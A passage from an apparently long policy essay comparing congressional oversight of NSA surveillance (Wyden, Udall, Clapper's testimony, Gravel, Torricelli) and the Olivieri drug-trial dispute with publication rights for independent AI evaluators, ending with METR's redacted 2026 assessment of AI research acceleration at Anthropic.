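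The agencies' own coordinating office confirmed these facts, so people could believe them without trusting a senator's judgment. The office released them while Congress was considering whether to extend Section 702, but "without any details", according to *Court Said Wiretap Violated Constitution's 4th Amendment* (Litvan, 2012). The public did not know what the agencies had collected, how many people it affected, or whether the problem was over. Privacy SOS's *Government admits NSA violated our Fourth Amendment rights, but won't say how* (2012) summarized the office as admitting that the government had violated the rights of an unspecified number of people on one occasion.

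The phrase "on at least one occasion" referred to a FISA court opinion of 3 October 2011, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2013) released in August 2013, after the leak. According to Senator Ron Wyden's office (2013), the opinion showed that the NSA had knowingly acquired tens of thousands of entirely domestic communications under a law written to prevent that. The phrase was accurate, but it could equally have described a mistake involving a single wiretap. An overseer who has officials approve each sentence gets facts that are hard to dismiss, but the officials still control how serious those facts sound. Congress extended Section 702 at the end of 2012, eight months before the public could read the opinion.

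### The question to Clapper

In the summer of 2012 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a conference it was completely false that the agency had dossiers on millions of people. Wyden thought this misled the public, since an agency can hold a person's phone records without calling them a dossier. When Alexander did not clarify the remark, Wyden decided to put the question to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence. Wyden wrote that he sent it to Clapper's office a day in advance (Wyden, 2013, *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper's Statements About Collection on Americans*).

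Near the end of an open hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked Clapper for a yes-or-no answer on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions, or even hundreds of millions, of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden asked, "It does not?" Clapper said, "Not wittingly", and added that the agency might collect some data inadvertently. Wyden ended the exchange by saying he would send more questions in writing.

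Because Wyden asked about "any type of data at all", Clapper could not avoid the question by relying on a narrow meaning of "dossier". The question was controversial because an honest yes would have revealed the program and a public refusal to answer would have strongly hinted at it. Robert Turner, a national security scholar at the University of Virginia, said in *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) that anyone watching would have taken a refusal as a yes. He blamed Wyden for making Clapper choose between lying to Congress and disclosing a secret. President Barack Obama also said that Clapper had been caught "between a rock and a hard place".

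Wyden replied that Clapper had declined to answer other questions at the same hearing, and that he would not have asked this one if Clapper's staff had asked him to leave it out. Clapper's office later said that its staff had the question in advance but that Clapper himself had not seen it. Even if that explains his answer, it does not explain why his office did not correct it publicly until the program had been exposed. Wyden's staff had contacted Clapper's office soon after the hearing, and Clapper (2013) confirms that his staff privately acknowledged the error.

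In March an attentive viewer would have come away misinformed, because Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied that the program existed. The exchange attracted almost no attention. Someone who had followed Wyden since 2011 might have wondered why a senator with his access had phrased the question so carefully, or why he sounded surprised by the answer, but most people had no reason to. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, observed that Clapper misled the public rather than the intelligence committee, whose members already knew about the program.

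This was the worst result of the senators' approach, though the false answer was Clapper's. Their secrecy obligations now covered an official falsehood as well as the program, and for nearly three months Wyden knew that the public record was wrong and did not say so. Such a question can warn the public only if the official tells the truth or declines to answer. If he answers falsely, the overseer has helped to reassure the people he was trying to warn.

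The exchange became valuable only after the leak. Clapper first said he had meant that the NSA did not go "voyeuristically" through Americans' emails, which Wyden had not asked about. He then told NBC that he had answered in the "least most untruthful" manner. In a letter to Feinstein dated 21 June 2013, he wrote that his answer was "clearly erroneous" because he had been thinking of Section 702 and did not think of Section 215. Wyden told Contorno a year later that he found this explanation hard to believe, but was more troubled that officials had deliberately left the record uncorrected.

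### An error the senators could not name

The last of these warnings came after the leak. On 18 June 2013 the NSA posted a fact sheet about its surveillance powers. Six days later Wyden and Udall (2013) wrote to Alexander that the fact sheet contained an inaccurate statement about Section 702. They called the error significant because it made Americans' privacy protections look much stronger than they were. They identified the statement only in a classified attachment.

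The letter also quoted a second statement that the senators could discuss openly. The fact sheet said that the NSA must promptly destroy irrelevant communications of Americans that it had accidentally collected. The senators called this "somewhat misleading" because it implied that the agency could count the Americans whose messages it held, or that the law did not let it deliberately search for a particular American's records. Officials had repeatedly told them that the agency could not make such a count.

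Alexander (2013) replied the next day that the fact sheet "could have more precisely described" the requirements for collection under Section 702, and listed the limits in the statute. He rejected the second complaint, saying that the sheet had implied neither thing. The NSA took the sheet off its website the same day, according to HuffPost's *NSA Deletes Surveillance 'Fact' Sheet* (2013). An agency official said the removal had nothing to do with the letter. Techdirt found that hard to believe in *NSA Deletes Fact Sheet On NSA Spying* (2013), and the timing supports its doubts.

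Readers could tell that the NSA had overstated a privacy protection under Section 702, but not which one, and Alexander's list of legal limits did not identify the incorrect sentence in the fact sheet. The open half of the letter was more useful to outsiders. In emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2013), Wheeler read it as confirmation that the NSA searched Section 702 data for information about particular Americans. The letter supports her at least on the law, because the senators treated as misleading the suggestion that such searches were forbidden.

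This warning drew a quicker response than any earlier one. The senators had asked only for the correction of one document, and officials could check the complaint against the classified attachment. The senators also wrote less than three weeks after the leak had shown the public that their earlier warnings were sound, when another false statement would have been especially damaging to the agency.

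### The leak and what followed

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a FISA court order that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. It directed the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. According to EFF, which had sued in October 2011 to learn how the government interpreted Section 215, the order publicly revealed the secret interpretation. The public could now understand what the senators had been hinting at for two years, and by the next day PolitiFact had reprinted their letters to Holder.

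In June Obama told Clapper to declassify as much as possible about the programs, and by September officials had released several of the court opinions that Wyden had been requesting since 2008. On 30 July Udall recalled his speech of two years earlier and called for an end to the bulk collection of phone records, which he could now describe publicly (Congressional Record, 2013).

The senators could also argue openly about whether the program worked. In June they and 24 colleagues had asked Clapper for cases in which the phone records provided intelligence the government could not have obtained otherwise. Clapper cited two investigations. The senators replied that officials had not shown the program's unique value, and that in both cases the government could have got the information with a court order or an emergency authorization (Wyden and Udall, 2013).

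The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the dispute with access to classified material. In January 2014 its majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and recommended ending it. Two of the five members disagreed with the legal conclusion. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. This finding supported the doubts about the program's value that the senators had mentioned in March 2012 but had not been able to explain.

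In May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the program illegal. The ACLU had sued days after the leak. As a Verizon customer, it could cite the published order as evidence that the NSA was collecting its records. A coded warning could not have provided that evidence. The government argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The judges rejected this, partly because many members of Congress had not known about the program. Wyden had made the same point to the Senate before the 2011 vote.

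Section 215 was due to expire at midnight on 31 May 2015. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, tried to extend it briefly but failed, as he acknowledged that day in the Congressional Record's *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015). The USA FREEDOM Act became law on 2 June. It banned bulk collection under Section 215 and replaced it with what Senator Patrick Leahy, one of its sponsors, called "a more targeted program". Under the new program, the phone companies kept their records, and the government had to request those connected with a specific search term. Wyden voted on the bill, but Udall had lost his seat in the November 2014 election.

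### Why they stopped short of disclosure

The senators gave several reasons for not revealing more. Wyden cited the Senate's rules. He could have lost his seat for breaking them, even though the Speech or Debate Clause protected him in court.

Wyden and Udall also believed in much of the secrecy. Wyden said he was as committed as anyone to protecting sensitive sources and methods. If he had read the classified paper aloud, he would have revealed the phone records program as well as the legal interpretation, and he would have done so on his own authority. The amendment and the requests to declassify sentences left the executive branch to decide whether to disclose them.

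Another reason was their concern for the intelligence agencies. In his 2011 speech, Wyden argued that secret interpretations would eventually come out and that the backlash would make it harder for the agencies to do their jobs. He and Udall made the same case to Holder in their September 2011 letter, urging him to start an informed public debate before the truth came out another way. This was a sensible reason for officials to publish the interpretations, but it gave a senator much less reason to reveal them.

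Outsiders disagreed about whether the senators were being prudent or timid. One commenter on Techdirt's report about the September letter told them to say what they knew. Another, from Oregon, replied that Wyden would lose the committee seat that let him learn such things, and that a worse senator would probably replace him. The case for AI testers staying quiet to keep their access is similar. Both arguments are weak if access doesn't let an overseer change anything, and in 2011 Wyden and Udall had not been able to change this program.

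### Whether the warnings prepared the reform

There is strong evidence that only the leak mattered. Before June 2013, the senators lost the PATRIOT Act vote by a wide margin, failed to get the interpretation published, and could not get Clapper's answer corrected. The NSA was still collecting phone records in bulk when the leak came. Within three months, the government had released opinions it had withheld for years. Techdirt's *Senator Wyden* (2013), a sympathetic source, noted that people had mostly ignored Wyden's efforts before the leak. Even Clapper later said that the debate Snowden created "needed to happen", according to Techdirt's *James Clapper Admits That The Debate Snowden Created 'Needed To Happen'*.

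The wait was longer than two years. Legislators had been hinting at a problem since 2009, when Feingold and three members of the House Judiciary Committee asked for more public information about Section 215 (Common Dreams, 2013).

On the other side, Wyden's office says that he "led the fight" to end the surveillance, and Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* argued that the public's reaction had shown the warnings to be right. Neither source is neutral, and the warnings could have been right without causing the reform. But they did leave language that reformers could use. By May 2011 the senators had already drafted a requirement that records be connected to terrorism or spying, which would have blocked bulk collection. Their phrase "secret interpretation" appeared in press coverage and in EFF's account of its lawsuit.

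The warnings also made it harder to claim that Congress had knowingly approved the program. In November 2013 the Senate Intelligence Committee (2013) stated that information about it had been available to every senator before the 2011 vote. That was true, but Wyden had already objected on the record that many members did not know what they were renewing. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman who had helped write the PATRIOT Act, said after the leak that he had not known about the program either. Without the senators' earlier speeches and letters, this complaint could have looked like an excuse invented once the program became unpopular.

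The warnings probably helped people interpret the leak and gave reformers a head start, but there is no sign that they would have ended the program by themselves. Nobody can say how much they sped up the reform. The Verizon order was startling enough to cause an uproar without the warnings, and Congress still took two years to change the law.

Snowden has said that Clapper's statements helped motivate him to leak the classified documents, according to Texas Public Radio (2013). They cannot have been his only reason, since he had begun contacting journalists before the hearing. But if they did influence him, Wyden's question helped make the program public, because it drew a false answer that angered someone willing to break the secrecy rules Wyden was following.

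## The case for disclosing anyway: what protects a legislator

Wyden and Udall could have described the phone records program on the Senate floor in May 2011, and no prosecutor could have charged them for it. In *Whose Secrets?* (2013), Josh Chafetz, a law professor at Cornell, credited them with turning a "deep secret", one whose existence outsiders do not suspect, into a shallower one. But he also suggested that they should have revealed the secret interpretation itself. "Where is the Gravelian spirit?" he asked, referring to Mike Gravel, the Alaska senator who put the Pentagon Papers on the public record in 1971.

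Bruce Ackerman of Yale Law School had urged Wyden that August to "let Americans know the truth", even if that meant revealing some of what Wyden had heard in secret sessions. Ackerman did not want people to vote in 2014 while still unsure of the basic facts, according to an extract in Goldsmith's *Bruce Ackerman on Congressional Publication of Classified Information* (2013). Gravel was blunter, telling Common Dreams (2013) that Wyden and Udall were "extremely fine Senators" who lacked the guts to put principle first.

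All three made these comments after the leak had made the outline of the program public. Their argument is stronger when applied to 2011. A senator could have said in one sentence that the government was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, without naming a phone company or explaining how analysts searched the data. The Senate would have known what it was renewing, and voters would have learned most of what the Verizon order revealed two years later.

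### What the Constitution protects

Under the Speech or Debate Clause, in Article I, section 6 of the Constitution, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in the debates of either chamber. The provision just before it protects them from arrest while they attend a session, except in cases of "Treason, Felony, and Breach of the Peace".

A speech in Congress is immune whatever secrets it contains. Publishing classified information can be a felony, but the exception for felonies limits only the protection from arrest. It does not apply to the separate protection for speech, and courts have never read it that way. Readers argued about whether it does in the comments on a blog post, Ackerman's *National Security and the Speech and Debate Clause* (2013). The clause exists to let legislators debate "without intimidation or threats from the Executive Branch",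 as Justice Byron White put it in a passage that Demos quotes.

### Gravel and the Pentagon Papers

The Pentagon Papers were the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked them, wanted Congress to hold hearings and first approached Senators Fulbright, McGovern and Mathias. According to Chafetz, the senators were initially supportive but grew reluctant, so Ellsberg went to the newspapers. By late June 1971 the Nixon administration had obtained court orders against publication, and the Supreme Court was considering the case.

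Gravel, then in his first term, planned to read the papers aloud on the Senate floor. He told The Intercept (2014) that he had himself fitted with a colostomy bag so that he would not need breaks. An unexpected procedural move stopped him, so he called a late-night hearing of the subcommittee on buildings and grounds, which he chaired, with almost no notice to its other members. He read until his dyslexia and emotions kept him from continuing. Then he asked for unanimous consent to put the rest into the record, and nobody was there to object. He gave copies to reporters afterwards.

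This put about 4,100 of the 7,800 pages on the record, with some names removed. The Supreme Court lifted the orders against the newspapers the next day, so Gravel's hearing mattered less than it might have. He also arranged for Beacon Press, a Boston publisher, to publish a version as a book.

A grand jury investigating the leak then summoned one of his aides, and Gravel went to court to block the questioning. The government never charged Gravel, although Common Dreams wrote that it prosecuted him. The dispute over what a grand jury could ask led to the main ruling on the subject, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gravel v. United States* (1972).

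The Court held that nobody outside the Senate could question Gravel about what he said and did at the hearing, including putting the papers on the record. It extended the same immunity to his aide for any act that the clause would have protected if Gravel had done it himself, reasoning that a modern senator cannot do the job alone.

The grand jury could, however, ask about the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not part of the Senate's work of debating, voting and investigating. It could also ask the aide questions about other people's crimes, such as how someone had obtained the papers, provided those questions did not touch on protected legislative acts.

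The justices split 5 to 4, as Common Dreams reported, but the dissenters wanted wider protection, so no justice doubted that the reading itself was immune. Ackerman called the ruling unanimous, which is right only on that point.

Wyden's legal protection therefore depended partly on where he spoke. He could describe the phone records program in a floor speech or at a hearing with immunity under the Speech or Debate Clause, and an aide who helped draft the speech would share that immunity. He could face prosecution if he gave the same description to a reporter. The clause would not protect an intelligence officer who gave him the documents, wherever Wyden spoke.

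### What the Senate can do to its own members

The clause bars questions "in any other Place", so a member's own chamber may still ask them. Senator Sam Ervin, arguing for the Senate in Gravel's case, told the justices that Gravel might well have broken Senate rules, but that only the Senate could judge him. The Constitution lets each house punish its members, and expel one by a two-thirds vote.

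Expulsion is very rare. The Senate has not expelled anyone since the Civil War, and the House has expelled only three members since then, two over corruption and a third, George Santos, in 2023. Censure and removal from a committee are more realistic threats because they require only a simple majority.

The intelligence committee cannot remove a member by itself, since the Senate decides on any punishment. But under the rules in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, party leaders strongly influence who gets a seat, so a senator who angers them might lose the seat in the next Congress. Even warnings without details can bring threats. The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA's Biggest Backers* reports that in April 2026 the committee's chairman told Wyden there would be "consequences".

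### Section 8, the lawful route

A senator can also seek disclosure without breaking any rule, by asking for a vote under section 8 of S. Res. 400. The resolution sets these time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The committee votes on disclosure | Five days after any member asks |
| The committee tells the Senate's two party leaders, consults them and notifies the President | None |
| The President objects personally and in writing | Five days after notice |
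| The two leaders jointly, or a majority of the committee, refer the dispute to the Senate | None |
| The chairman reports the matter to the Senate | The first day the Senate sits after the committee votes to refer it |
| The Senate takes it up in closed session | The fourth sitting day after the report, or earlier if the leaders agree |
| The Senate votes in open session, without debate | Normally by the end of the ninth sitting day after the report |

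The Senate can approve disclosure of all or part of the information, refuse it, or return the decision to the committee. Chafetz notes that opponents cannot filibuster the proposal. According to Point of Order, the Senate added the consultation with party leaders in 2004, presumably to give them a chance to settle the dispute before the President got formal notice.

If nobody stalled at the two steps without deadlines, the process could take about a month. The committees received the Justice Department's classified paper nearly four months before the Senate renewed Section 215 in May 2011, so Wyden and Udall had time to try it.

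Senators on the committee probably did not know about section 8. Nobody had used the provision in the committee's nearly 40 years, according to a McClatchy report carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2013). Common Dreams reported that Wyden and Tom Coburn, a Republican on the committee, both told McClatchy they had not known it existed. Wyden's admission is surprising because he had spent years asking the executive branch to release information. Knowing about section 8 might not have helped him, though, since the committee's majority supported the program.

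Even a losing vote could have been useful. Chafetz argues that if the public knew senators were fighting over whether to release something, members would have to explain their votes. But the committee may interpret its secrecy rules to bar members from revealing that anyone asked for a vote. Michael Stern, a former congressional lawyer who writes Point of Order, thought Ackerman would do better to attack that interpretation than to encourage senators to act alone.

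The committee had a good opportunity to use section 8 in 2014. That April it voted to release the summary of its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, but it sent the text to the White House for declassification. Months of argument over redactions followed. The White House insisted on blacking out even pseudonyms, which Wyden said would hide whether the same officials had repeatedly made false statements. The summary came out in December. The full report was still classified in 2021, when the Senate sent its lawyers to oppose a lawsuit seeking the report's release, according to the Congressional Record (2021).

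### The Nunes memo

The House has a similar procedure, and its intelligence committee used it in 2018. Republican staff for the chairman, Devin Nunes, had written a four-page classified memo accusing the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading the FISA court when they applied to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The committee voted along party lines on 29 January to publish the memo. The FBI said publicly that it had "grave concerns" about facts it left out.

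President Trump had five days to object. Instead, he declassified the memo on 2 February, and the committee published it that day, so the full House never had to vote. Three days later the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply. This time Trump refused to clear the text as written, and a redacted version came out on 24 February. The Democrats accepted the redactions rather than take the dispute to a House vote.

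The Nunes memo shows that a committee can publish secrets over an agency's protests in less than a week. But the President supported that release, and the majority published its account of the dispute three weeks before the public could read the minority's. In 2011 Wyden and Udall would have needed the procedure to work despite opposition from the President and most of the committee. Neither chamber has ever voted to override a President's objection under these rules.

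### Torricelli and the CIA in Guatemala

Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee, skipped the procedure. In March 1995 he wrote to President Bill Clinton that a paid CIA informant in Guatemala was behind the killings of an American citizen and a Guatemalan married to an American, and that officials had covered this up. He gave the letter to the *New York Times*. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the CIA's acting director called the cover-up charge "completely false and utterly irresponsible".

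Torricelli had gone to a newspaper, so he could not count on the Speech or Debate Clause to protect him. He had also sworn not to reveal classified information, an oath the House had introduced that January for anyone who wanted access to such information.

In a floor speech on 7 April, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), he said that executive branch officials had brought him the information. Before writing, he had confirmed with the intelligence committee that it had never given him classified information about Guatemala, and had consulted the House minority leader, Richard Gephardt. He argued that the secrecy oath conflicted with his oath to uphold the Constitution and with every citizen's duty not to help conceal a crime. He asked the House ethics committee for guidance because he expected other members to face the same conflict.

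The House ethics committee did not punish Torricelli. It found the secrecy oath ambiguous because the oath covered information received "in the course of" a member's House service, which might not include a tip from an official acting alone. The committee then removed the ambiguity with guidance issued in July 1995, according to the House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct's *Summary of Activities* (1997). The guidance said that the oath covered classified information received from anyone during a member's term. It also required members who were unsure whether sensitive information was classified to make a good-faith effort to find out before revealing it. A member who did the same thing today could not rely on the ambiguity that protected Torricelli.

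Torricelli was right to raise the alarm. Later that year, the CIA dismissed two senior officers over its conduct in Guatemala, and in 1996 the President's Intelligence Oversight Board criticized the agency for failing to keep Congress properly informed. But he was apparently wrong to say that the informant had ordered the killings, an important detail for which the board did not find reliable evidence.

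### Udall's speech after his defeat

Udall lost his seat in November 2014, while the White House was still arguing with the committee over the interrogation report. Gravel urged him to put all 6,000 pages on the record before he left. Gravel told The Intercept that Udall's defeat had removed the two best reasons not to, other senators' disapproval and the Senate's power to punish him.

Udall chaired an Armed Services subcommittee, so he could have tried to copy Gravel's late-night hearing. The rules normally require a week's notice but allow less for good cause. Entering the report into the record without reading it aloud would still have required unanimous consent, and this time colleagues would have been watching for the attempt.

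On 10 December, the day after the committee published its summary, Udall gave a Senate speech about the Panetta Review, a set of internal CIA papers that examined the agency's own records of the interrogation program. The papers, named after former director Leon Panetta, were still treated as classified by the CIA. Udall said the review found that the agency had repeatedly given Congress, the President and the public inaccurate information about how well its coercive methods worked. This finding contradicted the CIA's formal response to the committee's report. He called the review a "smoking gun" and said the agency's director, John Brennan, should resign.

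The Senate took no action against Udall, and his term ended three weeks later. Feinstein had already told the Senate in March that the review supported some of the committee's findings. Udall gave a fuller account of its conclusions but did not put the review or the full interrogation report on the record. In 2015 a federal judge allowed the CIA to keep the review from a journalist who had sued for it.

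### Irreversible harm and fewer briefings

Stern set out the case against disclosure by a lone member in Point of Order's *Congressional Release of Classified Information and the Speech or Debate Clause* (2013). If the Senate let Wyden reveal secrets without punishment, it would have trouble stopping the next senator, whose judgment might be worse. Eventually someone would damage national security or provoke a backlash, and the executive branch would have an excuse to tell Congress less. Stern thought a member should at least try the committee procedure in section 8 before acting alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Senator Wyden Reveal Classified Information on the Senate Floor?* (2013) also leaned toward that procedure.

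Chafetz doubted that legislators are especially reckless. Gravel left out almost half of the Pentagon Papers. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who made the two largest indiscriminate releases of recent years, both had ties to the executive branch. If legislators were more willing to consider publishing secrets, future leakers might come to them first, and an elected official would decide what to hold back. Chafetz also pointed out that executive officials regularly leak secrets that help their own side, so their warnings about harm are not neutral.

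Gravel's restraint is reassuring, but it is only one case. Torricelli was careful too, yet he seems to have accused the informant of more than the evidence supported. An oversight committee lets its members test a claim against the agency's answer before they publish it. Wyden and Udall were in a better position than Torricelli. They had the government's own written description of the program, so they were unlikely to be wrong about what it did. They could have misjudged how much the program helped to stop attacks, although the privacy board's later findings suggest they had not.

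There is some evidence that agencies retaliate by cutting off information. In September 1975 a House committee chaired by Otis Pike published intelligence material over the Ford administration's objections, and the President stopped giving it classified documents. He resumed within weeks, after the committee agreed not to publish material if he objected in writing, unless a court ruled otherwise. The following January the House voted to withhold the committee's final report until the President cleared it.

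Chafetz argues that Congress can fight back by cutting an agency's funds, holding officials in contempt or refusing to pass laws the President wants. Ackerman thought officials would doom the 2015 renewal of the PATRIOT Act if they boycotted secret hearings. But only a majority can use these powers. The House backed down in the Pike dispute, and two senators on the losing side of the 2011 renewal could hardly have expected the Senate to defend them.

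A total cutoff would be harder now, because the law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees informed. Agencies could still give vaguer briefings, or share more of their information about covert operations only with the Gang of Eight. The other members of the committee would then learn less because of a disclosure they had not made.

The Gravel and Torricelli cases are limited evidence about this danger. Both men got their information from leaks rather than confidential briefings, so neither gave an agency much reason to regret having briefed Congress. Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts congressman, is a closer comparison. In 1974 he revealed secret testimony, which he had read in a House committee's files, about American efforts against Chile's president, Salvador Allende. Chafetz writes that the ethics committee did not discipline him because it found that the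 information had not been properly classified. But the Armed Services Committee closed its classified files to him.

### Why so few members do it

According to The Intercept, by 2014 no senator had made a disclosure on the scale of Gravel's in more than 40 years. Fear of prison cannot explain this. Formal punishment does not explain it well either, because the Senate did not discipline Gravel or Udall, and Torricelli won a Senate seat the year after his ethics case ended.

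The informal consequences are probably worse. Gravel said the Senate was a club whose members put heavy pressure on anyone who defied the majority. Harrington lost access to secrets, which is a severe penalty for a legislator whose influence depends on knowing them. Wyden would have risked losing the committee seat that made his warnings worth hearing.

Some members stay silent for reasons other than fear. Many who see secret programs approve of them, and those who seek a seat on the intelligence committee are likely to respect secrecy already. Wyden told *Rolling Stone* that he thought "all the time" about reading the material into the record, but that a watchdog should try to work within the rules.

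Udall's case helps separate these reasons because his circumstances changed sharply. In June 2013, with an election ahead, he said he had done everything short of leaking classified information and would not do that. After his defeat, he described the conclusions of a classified review on the Senate floor, which suggests the risk to his career had held him back. Yet he left the full report secret even when he had little to lose, so he must have had other reasons too.

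The immunity also does not protect the people who give a legislator information. Richard Nuccio, the State Department official who told Torricelli about the informant, lost his security clearance after the CIA overruled his own department. A government AI tester, who is not in Congress and so lacks this immunity, would be in Nuccio's position.

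## The case for settling the right to publish before access begins

An AI tester lacks a senator's immunity but has some bargaining power before testing begins. Developers want outside tests partly because they add credibility, and a tester that dislikes the terms can still decline. Neither side knows yet what the results will be, so a developer that rejects a fair publication term looks as if it expects bad ones.

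Once the tester has signed the agreement and found a problem, the developer knows how much it stands to lose from publication. The tester has already promised secrecy and may need the developer's help to finish the work, so it has little left to bargain with. On this view, an overseer's freedom to warn the public depends mostly on what the two sides agree when they write the terms.

Wyden and Udall had no chance to negotiate a right to publish, because the Senate had set its terms before they joined. Medical research is more like AI testing, because in both a company supplies the product, grants access and writes the contract.

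### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, treated people with thalassemia, an inherited anemia that requires regular transfusions. The transfusions leave iron in the body, which can eventually damage the heart and liver. Patients removed the iron with a drug pumped under the skin for hours at a time, and many found this hard to keep up. Deferiprone, a drug they could swallow, looked promising in Olivieri's early work. In April 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with Apotex, a Canadian drug company, for a trial comparing the two treatments.

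The contract required the investigators to keep everything they learned in the trial secret while it ran and for a year afterward, unless Apotex agreed in writing to disclosure. It made no exception for telling patients about a new risk.

By early 1996 Olivieri believed that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients, whose iron was building up again. She told Apotex, which disagreed with her reading of the data. She then told the hospital's research ethics board, which instructed her to inform the patients and revise their consent forms. On 24 May 1996, after she had drafted the new forms, Apotex ended the Toronto trials and warned her that it would take legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

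She told the patients and the drug regulators anyway. In early 1997 she found what she considered a worse danger, that the drug might be speeding up liver scarring. Apotex sent more legal warnings, and she again informed patients and regulators. She and her co-authors published their findings in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998.

Three investigations looked into the affair. The hospital asked Arnold Naimark, a former university president, for a review. He reported in December 1998 that the hospital had lacked proper policies on such contracts, and he criticized Olivieri for not properly reporting the liver risk to the ethics board. A much longer inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers followed in October 2001. Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie, who conducted it, concluded that the criticism of Olivieri rested on incorrect information,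 that Apotex should not have threatened her, and that the hospital and the University of Toronto had failed to support her effectively. The university had been discussing a large donation from Apotex at the time. In December 2001 the body that licenses Ontario's doctors cleared Olivieri of misconduct and called her conduct "commendable".

She may have been wrong about the liver. A 2002 study co-written by Apotex staff found no progressive scarring, and regulators in Europe and later the United States approved the drug for patients who could not use the older treatment or did poorly on it. But in 1996 and 1997 patients were deciding whether to keep taking deferiprone, and she had a reasonable worry that they needed to hear. The contract let the company that hoped to sell the drug decide whether she could tell them.

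Olivieri spoke out despite the clause, but it let Apotex threaten her with a lawsuit when she had to act, and her employers gave her little help. As a doctor, she also had a duty to tell patients about risks, which gave her legal and ethical grounds for defying the contract. An AI tester has no such relationship with the people who might use a model or suffer from its misuse.

Hospitals and journals then acted against such clauses. In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed to stop accepting clauses that let a sponsor suppress information about risks to trial participants. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish studies whose sponsors could control the data or block publication. Michelle Mello and colleagues later surveyed research administrators at 107 American medical schools, and more than 85 percent said their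 institutions would reject a contract letting a sponsor decide whether results were published. A doctor who refused Apotex's clause in 1993 could have lost the trial to another hospital, but once most good hospitals refused such clauses, a company had far fewer places to run its trial.

### What a developer may cut

AI evaluators have no such common position. They usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and developers sometimes do not name them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). That paper proposes a profession of independent AI auditors with standard terms of engagement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) sets out terms for evaluators who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access to its systems, documents and staff.

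Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator and let a developer remove sensitive information from a report, but never a finding merely because it is unfavorable. They compare their limits with those proposed by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who would allow cuts to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories. A finding that a company's safeguards do not work is bad for business, so the ban on cutting unfavorable findings has to override the exception for commercially sensitive information.

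Brundage and colleagues would give the company more control over the public text. Its board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the auditor's full report. The company could then publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. This protects more secrets, but the auditor's main safeguard is the threat to withhold the attestation, which works only if readers expect one and notice when it is missing.

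### Disputes, deadlines and gaps in the report

The two papers handle disagreements differently. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Charnock and colleagues rely more on publicity and suggest that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. An evaluator could also take a serious problem to a senior safety employee, then to the company's board, and in exceptional cases to a government body. That body could receive a largely unredacted account.

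Arbitration works well for disputes over whether a paragraph contains a trade secret. It is less useful when an evaluator thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, because the arbitrator can rule on the paragraph but has no power over the model. In that case, the evaluator needs to be able to take the concern to government.

Deadlines get less attention. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a limited time to correct errors and request cuts, but they don't say how many days. They want detailed reports at least every quarter, which sets a rough outer limit. Brundage and colleagues ask that disputes not significantly delay an audit. A contract would need to specify the number of days, because a developer that dislikes a report can otherwise keep asking reasonable questions about it until the model has been on sale for months.

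Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to say whether any cuts are material to their conclusions. This is the smallest concession a developer could make, because it reveals no secret. Evaluators also already have some experience of doing this.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic described the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR would publish its results. Anthropic kept the authority to require cuts to certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

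The first large test of these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether findings depended heavily on the removed information. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

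Readers therefore knew how much they had to take on trust. METR was in a similar position to Wyden and Udall when they wrote to the Attorney General, except that METR had secured permission in advance and could list what was missing.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean well short of double. Only someone who had seen the private report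 and was free to discuss the difference could point this out.

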